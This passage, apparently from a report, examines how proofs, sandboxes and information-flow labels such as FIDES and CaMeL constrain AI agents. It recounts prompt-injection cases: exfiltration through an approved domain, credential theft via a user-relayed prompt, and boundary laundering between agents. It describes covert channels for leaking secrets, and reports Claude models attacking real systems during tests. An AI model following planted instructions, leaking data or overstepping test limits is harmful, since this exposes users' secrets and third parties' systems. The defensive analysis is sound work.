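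The key assumption is that the formula captures everything the real action will do. Wu and colleagues also model each action as having exactly one outcome. If a booking might cost either €900 or €2,100, a solver that checks only whether some outcome fits a €2,000 budget could approve the booking based on the lower price. The Airlock's obligation requires both prices to fit the budget.

### Conditions and policies in Lean

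*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to certify structured computations around a language model, including an agent's actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before and after it, and Lean checks the proof that they do. The key assumption is that the conditions include everything that matters.

Koomullil tested this assumption in a small file-system sandbox. The system blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set before the test. It didn't block any legitimate destructive actions. The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions were incomplete, not because Lean accepted a false proof, and the log showed which parts of the conditions needed extending to catch them.

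*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a similar check for financial agents. An AI system called Aristotle translates a firm's written policies into Lean, such as a rule that no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day. A trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof that it satisfies every rule. The paper reports no experiments. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of its Lean model of Cedar. Those tests evaluated access requests, so they don't show how long it would take to find and check a proof for each trade.

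This design depends on an accurate translation from English into Lean. If Aristotle represents a forbidden action with the symbol for a permitted one, Lean will approve a trade that violates the firm's policy. Rashie and Rashi recommend a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols. They also recommend that the firm first run the system alongside live agents without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with those of human compliance reviewers.

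## The assumptions on which a proof depends

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about a boundary follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for the machine the boundary runs on, the network around it or the services it contacts. If any assumption is false, then even with a valid proof the agent may do what the theorem rules out.

### Beneath the verified code

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that extend from a high-level specification down to the binary code the processor runs. According to the seL4 project's website, the proofs show that the kernel behaves precisely as specified, which rules out whole classes of common errors such as buffer overflows.

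The project also publishes the assumptions behind the proofs, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and related pages:

- The handwritten assembly code is correct.
- The boot code loads the kernel properly and leaves it in a consistent state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's cache and its table of recent address translations.
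- Devices with direct memory access (DMA), such as network cards, don't interfere with the kernel's memory.

Anyone who builds a system on seL4 has to ensure that these assumptions hold. A network card with DMA can write to memory without going through the kernel, so a proof about the kernel's code doesn't cover those writes. The builder can leave out such devices, add a component that restricts which memory each device can reach, or trust the device and its driver.

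Users of seL4 don't have to trust the compiler or linker, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output, at least for moderate optimization levels. PocketFlow's guarantee still depends on Dafny's compiler and the Python runtime. The seL4 developers review the unverified parts of the kernel by hand. They attribute the remaining assumptions to the limited resources of a research project, since other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. They also warn that some proved properties are unavailable on some platforms, and that users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has proved.

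The hardware assumption has failed in practice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. Rowhammer, the best-known weakness of this kind, violates that assumption because frequent access to one row of memory changes bits in neighboring rows.

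The proof checker is also in the trusted base, but it can be only a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to inspect thoroughly. The software around the checker needs as much care. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if something replaces a tool call's input after the Airlock has checked the proof, the proof is still valid but applies to a different call. The checker must also use the definitions and axioms that the parties agreed on, since a single false axiom can make any statement provable.

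Most agents run on kernels that are far larger than seL4 and have no proofs of this kind. In 2026, the Xint Code Research Team reported Copy Fail, the Linux privilege flaw that Moon and Varshney cite. It had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade, even though a great many people use and inspect the software.

If a verified framework like PocketFlow ran on a machine with such a flaw, Dafny would still accept its proof. The danger depends mostly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read mail and create events has no direct way to run a program that attacks the kernel. An agent with a shell can run one, and a successful attack may remove the file and network limits that the kernel was enforcing. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox beneath the framework to limit such damage, but if both depend on the same kernel, one flaw can defeat both.

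### Routes around the check

PocketFlow's theorem protects a real system only if every outside effect passes through the verified boundary, an assumption called effect exclusivity. In 2026, Anthropic found that a test environment had an unintended connection to the outside.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet through another organization's test environment and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. TechSpot reports that the three incidents spanned six runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. The incidents involved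 Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged the behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, which is standard for such tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

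The connection was already open, so the models could get online without breaking out of a sandbox. (OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure on July 21, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.) A correct proof about the test software would not have helped, because the false assumption was about the network around it. The prompt described a limit that nothing enforced and gave the models a reason to treat real companies as practice targets.

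Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the probability that a model will misuse an open connection, because we can't tell from the total how many runs had one.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Closing unintended routes to the internet would therefore not have prevented the incident.

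A route around the check may also exist only briefly. When someone opens a new project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder, and nothing in the folder should run until they agree. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that broke this rule. In the simplest, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before asking. Those settings could define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. A developer who downloaded a project just to review a proposed change could therefore run a stranger's command before they could refuse.

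Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine as cautiously as they would requests from the internet.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already covered start-up, but proofs often begin later. According to an older version of seL4's assumptions, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, the proof covers the kernel's operation after it has been loaded correctly into memory and brought into a consistent initial state. An induction that starts from a safe state doesn't show that the real system ever starts in one. In a proof-carrying contract, the Airlock's control step has to establish a safe state before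 the contract starts, so nobody has to assume anything about the state at signing, though the parties still have to trust the control step.

### From the records to the world

Even if a boundary's software is correct and nothing can bypass it, its decisions depend on records that may be wrong or incomplete. Ciliberto and colleagues address these problems with two separate conditions, fidelity and adequacy.

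Let *w* be the state of the world, including the money actually charged and the rooms hotels are holding. Let *s* be the state recorded by the system. The relation ρ(w, s) holds if *s* is a valid description of *w*. The description can be partial or cautious, so a recorded upper limit on spending is valid for any actual amount below that limit. As before, C(s) means the recorded state satisfies the contract. Safe(w) means the world has the protection the parties specified.

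Fidelity requires the records to remain a valid description of the world throughout an operation. If ρ(w, s) holds when the operation starts, then ρ(w′, s′) must hold for every world *w*′ and recorded state *s*′ that can occur together during the operation. The control step must also activate the contract only when the records describe the world.

Adequacy requires that, for every *w* and *s*,

ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w).

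The world-safety theorem adds these conditions to the four assumptions of the compliance theorem. It concludes that the world is safe at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The proof has three steps:

1. By the compliance theorem, the recorded state satisfies C at every instant.
2. The records describe the world when the contract starts, and every operation preserves this. By induction, they describe the world at every instant.
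3. Adequacy then gives Safe(w) at every instant.

### A payment record that omits a fee

Suppose the family's travel budget is €2,000 and the system has recorded €1,960 in bookings, so the records satisfy the contract. If the booking service has also charged a €60 fee that nobody recorded, the family has spent €2,020. Fidelity has failed because the record no longer covers all charges, as it was supposed to.

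The parties could instead define the record as the price before fees. The record would then be accurate, so fidelity would hold. But adequacy would now fail, because staying within the recorded limit would no longer keep actual spending within €2,000, and the family would still pay €2,020.

Ciliberto and colleagues show how to satisfy both conditions with a ledger of payment limits. For each payment *j*, let r<sub>j</sub> be the limit in the ledger, u<sub>j</sub> the limit that the payment provider has issued, and a<sub>j</sub> the total actually charged. The records describe the world if, for every payment,

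a<sub>j</sub> ≤ u<sub>j</sub> ≤ r<sub>j</sub>.

The contract requires the sum of all r<sub>j</sub> to be at most the budget *B*. Adding up the inequalities gives

Σ a<sub>j</sub> ≤ Σ r<sub>j</sub> ≤ B

so actual spending stays within the budget. Adequacy here is simple arithmetic.

Fidelity depends on two further conditions. First, only the Airlock's own software may request a payment from the provider, and it must record the limit before each request and never delete or lower an entry. Second, the provider must keep all charges, including fees, within the limit it issued.

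The ledger has to record each payment before the agent makes it. If it recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the agent could make two payments of €1,200 in quick succession, because the budget would still look untouched when it made the second. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by a fixed tolerance, the ledger has to include that tolerance. Because the ledger keeps its entries, it also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

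The Airlock's developers can prove that their code records each limit before paying, but not that the provider will respect the limit, because another company runs the provider's service.

If the agent in this example had the provider's credentials, it could bypass the boundary by paying a merchant directly and push spending over the budget. The ledger would still show spending within the budget, but it would no longer match the account. Adding such payments to the tool models would not repair the proof. If the agent might overspend during any call, it could never prove that a call was safe, so the Airlock would refuse every call.

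Because the Airlock isolates the agent, the developers can establish fidelity by studying only the tools and services, and the result applies to every agent. Isolation is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since an agent could have direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the contract or make the records false.

### Bookings that don't fit together

If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require them to match, the agent might book a flight to Rome on June 12 and a hotel in Milan from June 3 to June 6. The contract is satisfied, and fidelity holds because both bookings are real and the records describe them correctly. But the contract is inadequate because it allows a trip that is useless to the family.

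Once the parties have defined Safe(w), they can try to prove adequacy, and the attempt might expose the missing condition. But if the definition of Safe(w) also leaves out the dates and destinations, Lean will accept the proof. The PocketFlow specification that restricted an empty record passed its checks for a similar reason. Anthropic had a related problem when a network rule worked as written but data still left through an approved domain. Someone has to compare the definition with what people want, which Ciliberto and colleagues treat as a separate task from the proof.

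A true record can still be inadequate if its meaning is too weak. "The hotel confirmed this booking on May 2" remains true after the hotel cancels, whereas "the hotel is holding this room" does not. A contract that pays the travel agency based on the first statement may pay for a room that is no longer reserved. One solution is to record an expiry date with each confirmation and require the hotel to hold the room until then. A digital signature on the confirmation helps establish who sent it, but doesn't stop the hotel from canceling.

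Some assumptions will remain unproved, so Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording who is responsible for each one and what evidence supports it. In the ledger example, the developers could prove the order of recording and paying, the Airlock's operator could be responsible for the credentials, and the payment company could be responsible for the charge limit. The family might accept the risk that the contract doesn't cover everything it cares about. If the payment company later changes its rules, the parties can use the record to find every contract whose proof relied on the old ones. An agreement to pay compensation helps after an assumption fails, but doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

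### How far proofs can reach

A booking contract relies on a few facts about a few companies, but some researchers want proofs to cover much more of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues' program, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. Ciliberto and colleagues regard their contracts as a version of this approach for tool calls, in which the tool models describe the relevant part of the world.

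In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, and that physical, digital and social systems can all be modeled precisely. Engineers would create programs together with their proofs, often using AI to do the work, and build hardware that runs only programs that have proofs. Drones and DNA synthesis machines, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

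Critics of these programs accept that proofs work for software but doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complex cells. Better physics alone would not be enough, because the result also depends on the cells' initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and propose estimating that state from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

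In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, objects that the three-part framework still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

The objection is strongest against broad claims such as "this DNA is safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues also propose proving a much narrower claim, that a synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a precise description of the forbidden sequences and the machine, but not a simulation of the human body. It gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has described.

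Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the claim that the world is too complex. A model can include its own uncertainty. For people, it can allow a whole set of possible behaviors, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for each of them. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

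(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

A probabilistic guarantee makes the chance of error explicit, but it can be weak. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the lower bound on the probability of no errors falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the 0.1% figure first.

They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan, whereas a verifier's model has to cover every plan the specification forbids. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can examine them, though they may still be false.

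How accurate the model must be also depends on the adversary. Omohundro argues that weak models of a system often suffice against humans, but that a powerful AI would search for weaknesses in the model. This is a reason to model more of the system and to doubt any guarantee based on a rough approximation.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Designers can avoid some hard cases by building systems that are easy to verify, as with the restricted policy languages for agents, but they cannot do this with a human cell.

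### Applying the arguments to a sandbox

A digital sandbox avoids much of the objection about physics. The requirement that no delete call reaches Alice's mail service without permission concerns structured requests sent by the developer's own code. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend computer security as an early target because it is easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. A developer can also follow their advice to design for proof by leaving out the shell, keeping the interface narrow and writing the boundary in a language that has a verifier.

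Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. This rules out many proofs about a model's behavior, but not a proof like PocketFlow's, which assumes the model could request any action.

The objection still applies wherever a claim depends on something the developer doesn't control. Links inside an approved folder can defeat a rule about file paths, as with PocketFlow, so Anthropic warns that software must resolve them before it checks the path. A request that looks harmless may trigger an unknown bug in another company's server, and no practical model includes every server on the internet. The running system may also differ from the one in the proof, as it did when Anthropic's simulated targets turned out to be real. Remote attestation can confirm which software the Airlock is running, but not whether someone has connected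 the machine to the wrong network.

The wording of a guarantee therefore determines how much of the world the proof has to cover. "The agent emails only the addresses on Alice's list" is about requests leaving the boundary, and a developer can reasonably hope to prove it for a mail tool with known behavior. "No stranger finds out where Alice is having dinner" also depends on everyone on the list keeping the information to themselves.

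## Harm done through permitted actions

A boundary can work as its developers specified and still let an agent do serious damage. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, can reach only approved internet domains, including api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to call Anthropic's models. Anthropic learned from an outside report that data could leave through this domain. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the request because its destination was on the approved list, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

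Cowork needed the domain to query the model, but the same domain accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. A request could therefore satisfy the policy and still send the user's files to a stranger. Effect exclusivity held, because the agent had not bypassed the proxy, but the policy was inadequate. Anthropic had thought of the list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, since allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach through it.

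Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to this domain. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use a key that arrived in a file. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch data itself. The check can't run on Anthropic's servers, because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. But because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that took full control of the machine could presumably disable it.

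In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied the same weakness in experiments with a small open model. In their main example, a coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and a planted instruction tells it to include a secret. A sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm they measured, but it also blocked the legitimate uploads. The agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in a larger set. When a program outside the sandbox delivered the agent's approved requests, legitimate uploads worked again, but so did uploads containing the secret.

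Checking the contents of uploads helped only partly. Singh and Srinivasa blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. All the harmless tasks still worked, but two attacks succeeded by sending a secret value without the rest of its line. In a very small follow-up, a rule that accepted only an exact payload stopped both attack runs but also refused both harmless uploads because their formatting differed. When the rule was changed to ignore formatting differences, it accepted the harmless uploads and still stopped the attacks. Such a strict rule requires someone to know beforehand what the report should say.

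### When the user passes on the attack

Most policies assume that the user's own instructions are legitimate. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one of the setup steps was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt.

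The figure is for one well-written prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks work in general. Defenses in the model were little use here because they are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, and the user had typed the request. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Asking the user for approval wouldn't necessarily help either, because MiniScope trusts Alice's decisions about permissions and PAuth trusts the request she signs.

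The agent could do this only because it had access to both the credentials and the outside address. Limits on either would have stopped the theft, whoever wrote the instruction. When the researchers shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

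### Wrong arguments and bad combinations

An agent can use a permitted operation on the wrong target. Zhu and colleagues describe a Slack permission that covers a whole workspace. With that permission, an agent that should send salary figures to the head of finance could send them to a different colleague, and MiniScope would allow either message. A rule restricting the operation's arguments can prevent this if the request names the recipient, but not if the agent has to work out who the recipient is.

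In other cases, each call is acceptable on its own and the harm comes from the combination. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub. A stranger opens an issue in a company's public repository and asks for information from a private one. An employee's agent handles the issue and copies the private information into a public comment. The agent is allowed to read public issues, read the private repository, and post public comments. Removing any one of these permissions would stop the leak, but an agent that maintains both repositories has a use for all three.

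Several agents can produce such a combination even if none of them holds all the permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives an invented example with a requesting agent and an approving agent. The requester can read a restricted release only after the approver has agreed, and it can't write the approval itself. But it can write to the queue of evidence that the approver reads before deciding. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing odd, even though the requester can influence the decision meant to restrain it.

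Parisel proposes finding such pairs from the permissions alone. Two agents are linked if one can write something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. To measure how far a link reaches across the company, the method takes pairs of resources, one from each agent's permissions, and gives each pair the score

F × 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>

where D is the depth of the smallest department that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with their sensitivity. The highest score counts. In the example, the requester can write a market-risk report in Finance, and the approver can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the score is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219.

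This score equals the threshold chosen for the example, so a slightly higher threshold would have missed the pair. The threshold is a policy choice. The score shows only that influence is possible, not that the approver would believe false evidence. The method is more useful for choosing which pairs of agents to examine closely than for proving that a company's agents are safe together.

### False messages and delayed code

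An allowed message to an allowed recipient may still mislead. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the recommendation, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes the result to crude scoring, since its policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is fair, and this recommendation did little harm, but the same policy would also have passed on a review that falsely said the hotel had closed. Containment verification wouldn't catch such a review either, since Moon and Varshney leave deception and manipulation out of its scope.

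Code written in a sandbox can leave it by ordinary means and do harm elsewhere. Suppose a coding agent repairs a program in a sandbox that has no credentials or network access. Its change includes a script that does nothing harmful there. That night the company's build server, which has both, runs the script. The sandbox's limits don't apply on that machine. Stored instructions can also cause harm later. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions, because an instruction planted in that memory loads again each time the agent starts.

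### Labels that travel with data

The main technical defense against these failures is information-flow control, which makes the permission to act depend on the data involved. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result counts as trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who could read both may read the result.

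Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the readers would be Alex and Marco, and the reply could go out automatically. The GitHub attack fails for a similar reason. After the agent has read an untrusted issue and a private file, the policy forbids it to post in public.

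Applied to a whole conversation, these rules are severe. One email from a stranger makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, so Alice's agent could read Thursday's invitation but could no longer create the event. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, address this with FIDES, a system from Microsoft that keeps untrusted text out of the main model's sight. To check an inbox for a meeting request and add the meeting to a calendar, FIDES works like this:

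1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text in variables, and the main model sees only the variables' names.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer. If it is yes, it asks the second model to extract the details into another variable.
4. The main model creates the event with that variable, still without having seen the text.

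A yes or no from a stranger's email is untrusted, but a policy can accept it while refusing free text because one bit is hardly enough to hold an instruction. The stranger can still get the agent to create a false event by lying about the meeting, but can't get it to delete Alice's mail.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text and returns values to that program. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

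Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's address in it and send him a message. An attacker who writes in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written, but he may still get the quarantined model to return his own address as Bob's. The tags on the address show that it came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message.

CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to test it against rules such as "no isolating a computer from the network without approval" and "every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed". A monitor that stops bad runs can't enforce the second rule, but the model checker can test it in advance when the plan is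 fixed. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The conversion allows more paths than the program can take, so the checker may reject safe plans.

### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With policies in force, no attack achieved a forbidden flow of information. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. There were 152 real successes against an ordinary agent without policies. The test was somewhat favorable to FIDES because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a developer has to assign the labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

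The share of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack under way, was:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss in every area except travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For instance, some banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

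Palumbo and colleagues found a similar loss in task completion when they enforced the FIDES policy through FORGE. AgentDojo's standard agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under FORGE's own policy.

Published task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. According to Singh and Srinivasa, its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Differences in setup probably explain part of the variation. CaMeL's privileged model writes the code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, which AgentDojo's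 standard tool descriptions don't include.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They divided work among several agents, added the missing descriptions and ran CaMeL without its policies on data, so they measured only the effect of separating the models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models. Better models evidently lose less, but the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, still lost 13.4 points.

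Better models also need the defense less on these tests. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5 in 949 attempts. A benchmark that GPT-5.5 passes unaided can't show how much CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested in a large study. CaMeL's advantage is that it doesn't rely on the main model to recognize attacks.

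### Secure agents that are insecure together

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to also email the data to an outsider.

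The first two agents behaved correctly, because neither one's privileged model received the instruction. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model received the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that was untrusted in one agent became trusted in the next. They prove that it is possible in nearly any hierarchy of two or more such agents where some tool returns untrusted data.

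The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, while 0.2% succeeded when each agent had only its own protection. On the professional tasks, adding the second part lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing plan the agents follow.

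### The confinement problem

That remaining influence is an instance of a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program may have to send its owner a bill and could hide data in the amounts. It could also vary how much computing it does, so that another program on the same computer could read a message from the changing load. Lampson called a route like the changing load, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

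The approved domain in the Cowork case resembles the bill, because it was a legitimate channel that the product needed. Agents also have many covert channels, because they constantly choose among permitted actions. A choice among *k* options can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. If Alice's agent may offer a stranger any of 16 meeting times, each offer can carry 4 bits, so 32 ordinary meeting proposals could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

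FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers secrets the agent copies into its output but not secrets someone could infer from which tools it called or in what order. Its model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because noninterference, which also covers inferences from the agent's choices, would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. The small answers that FIDES can release also add up, since 100 yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits.

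*The LLMbda Calculus* shows that CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows but misses others. Suppose a program initially marks a customer as rich in a variable and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable can then go out and reveal that the balance is high. The ordinary code around the interpreter can also leak secrets because it retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks this dependence or limits the number of retries, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

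The same paper describes an agent with machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks these flows. With tracking always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. But the proofs don't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

The risk from covert channels depends on the adversary. A stranger who plants text in an email can't easily make an agent encode a key in meeting times if the model that chooses the times never reads the email, but a hostile model could do so without help. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, whereas MiniScope and containment verification allow for the possibility that it is hostile. Those two systems don't prevent covert channels either, because the meeting proposals are permitted calls.

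### Labels that are missing or too trusting

Information-flow control also can't ensure that data is true. In FIDES, a hostile email can cause the second model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the outgoing message itself to come from trusted sources, but then the agent could no longer summarize mail from strangers.

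Some label policies would also have failed when the employee ran the malicious prompt. One of Microsoft's example policies lets an agent share private data more widely if only trusted sources have influenced it, on the assumption that the user meant to share. The employee's prompt would have counted as trusted. A policy that also required every recipient to be an authorized reader would have stopped the credentials from leaving, but it would also interrupt users whenever they really did want to share something.

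Code that runs later is hard to control because its labels may not survive outside the agent. Microsoft and GitHub label files from a private repository as trusted. If a stranger's issue influences code that an agent writes and saves in that repository, a later session could receive the code labeled as trusted. The build server may not use labels at all.

### Are ordinary controls enough?

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that competition may force companies, governments and armies to stop checking what their AI systems do. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy Lee replies that organizations have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own ends, and that the usual precautions should work for agents too.

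Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to employees. A person does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, whereas a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it only what that task requires and delete it afterwards. He says that in most cases the sandbox needn't contain real user data. Work that leaves the sandbox can go through software companies' existing controls, such as automated tests, review by an experienced developer and a gradual, reversible release. These controls are the obvious defence against code that becomes dangerous later.

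Lee wants people to review an agent's finished proposals rather than approve each step. When he tried approving each step with Claude Code, he often didn't understand the requests and began giving blanket permission. Banks and hospitals already accept slow reviews because mistakes can have serious consequences, and a month spent checking a factory's plans matters little if construction takes years. Lee concedes that some organizations will supervise their agents badly, but he doesn't expect this to lead to an AI takeover.

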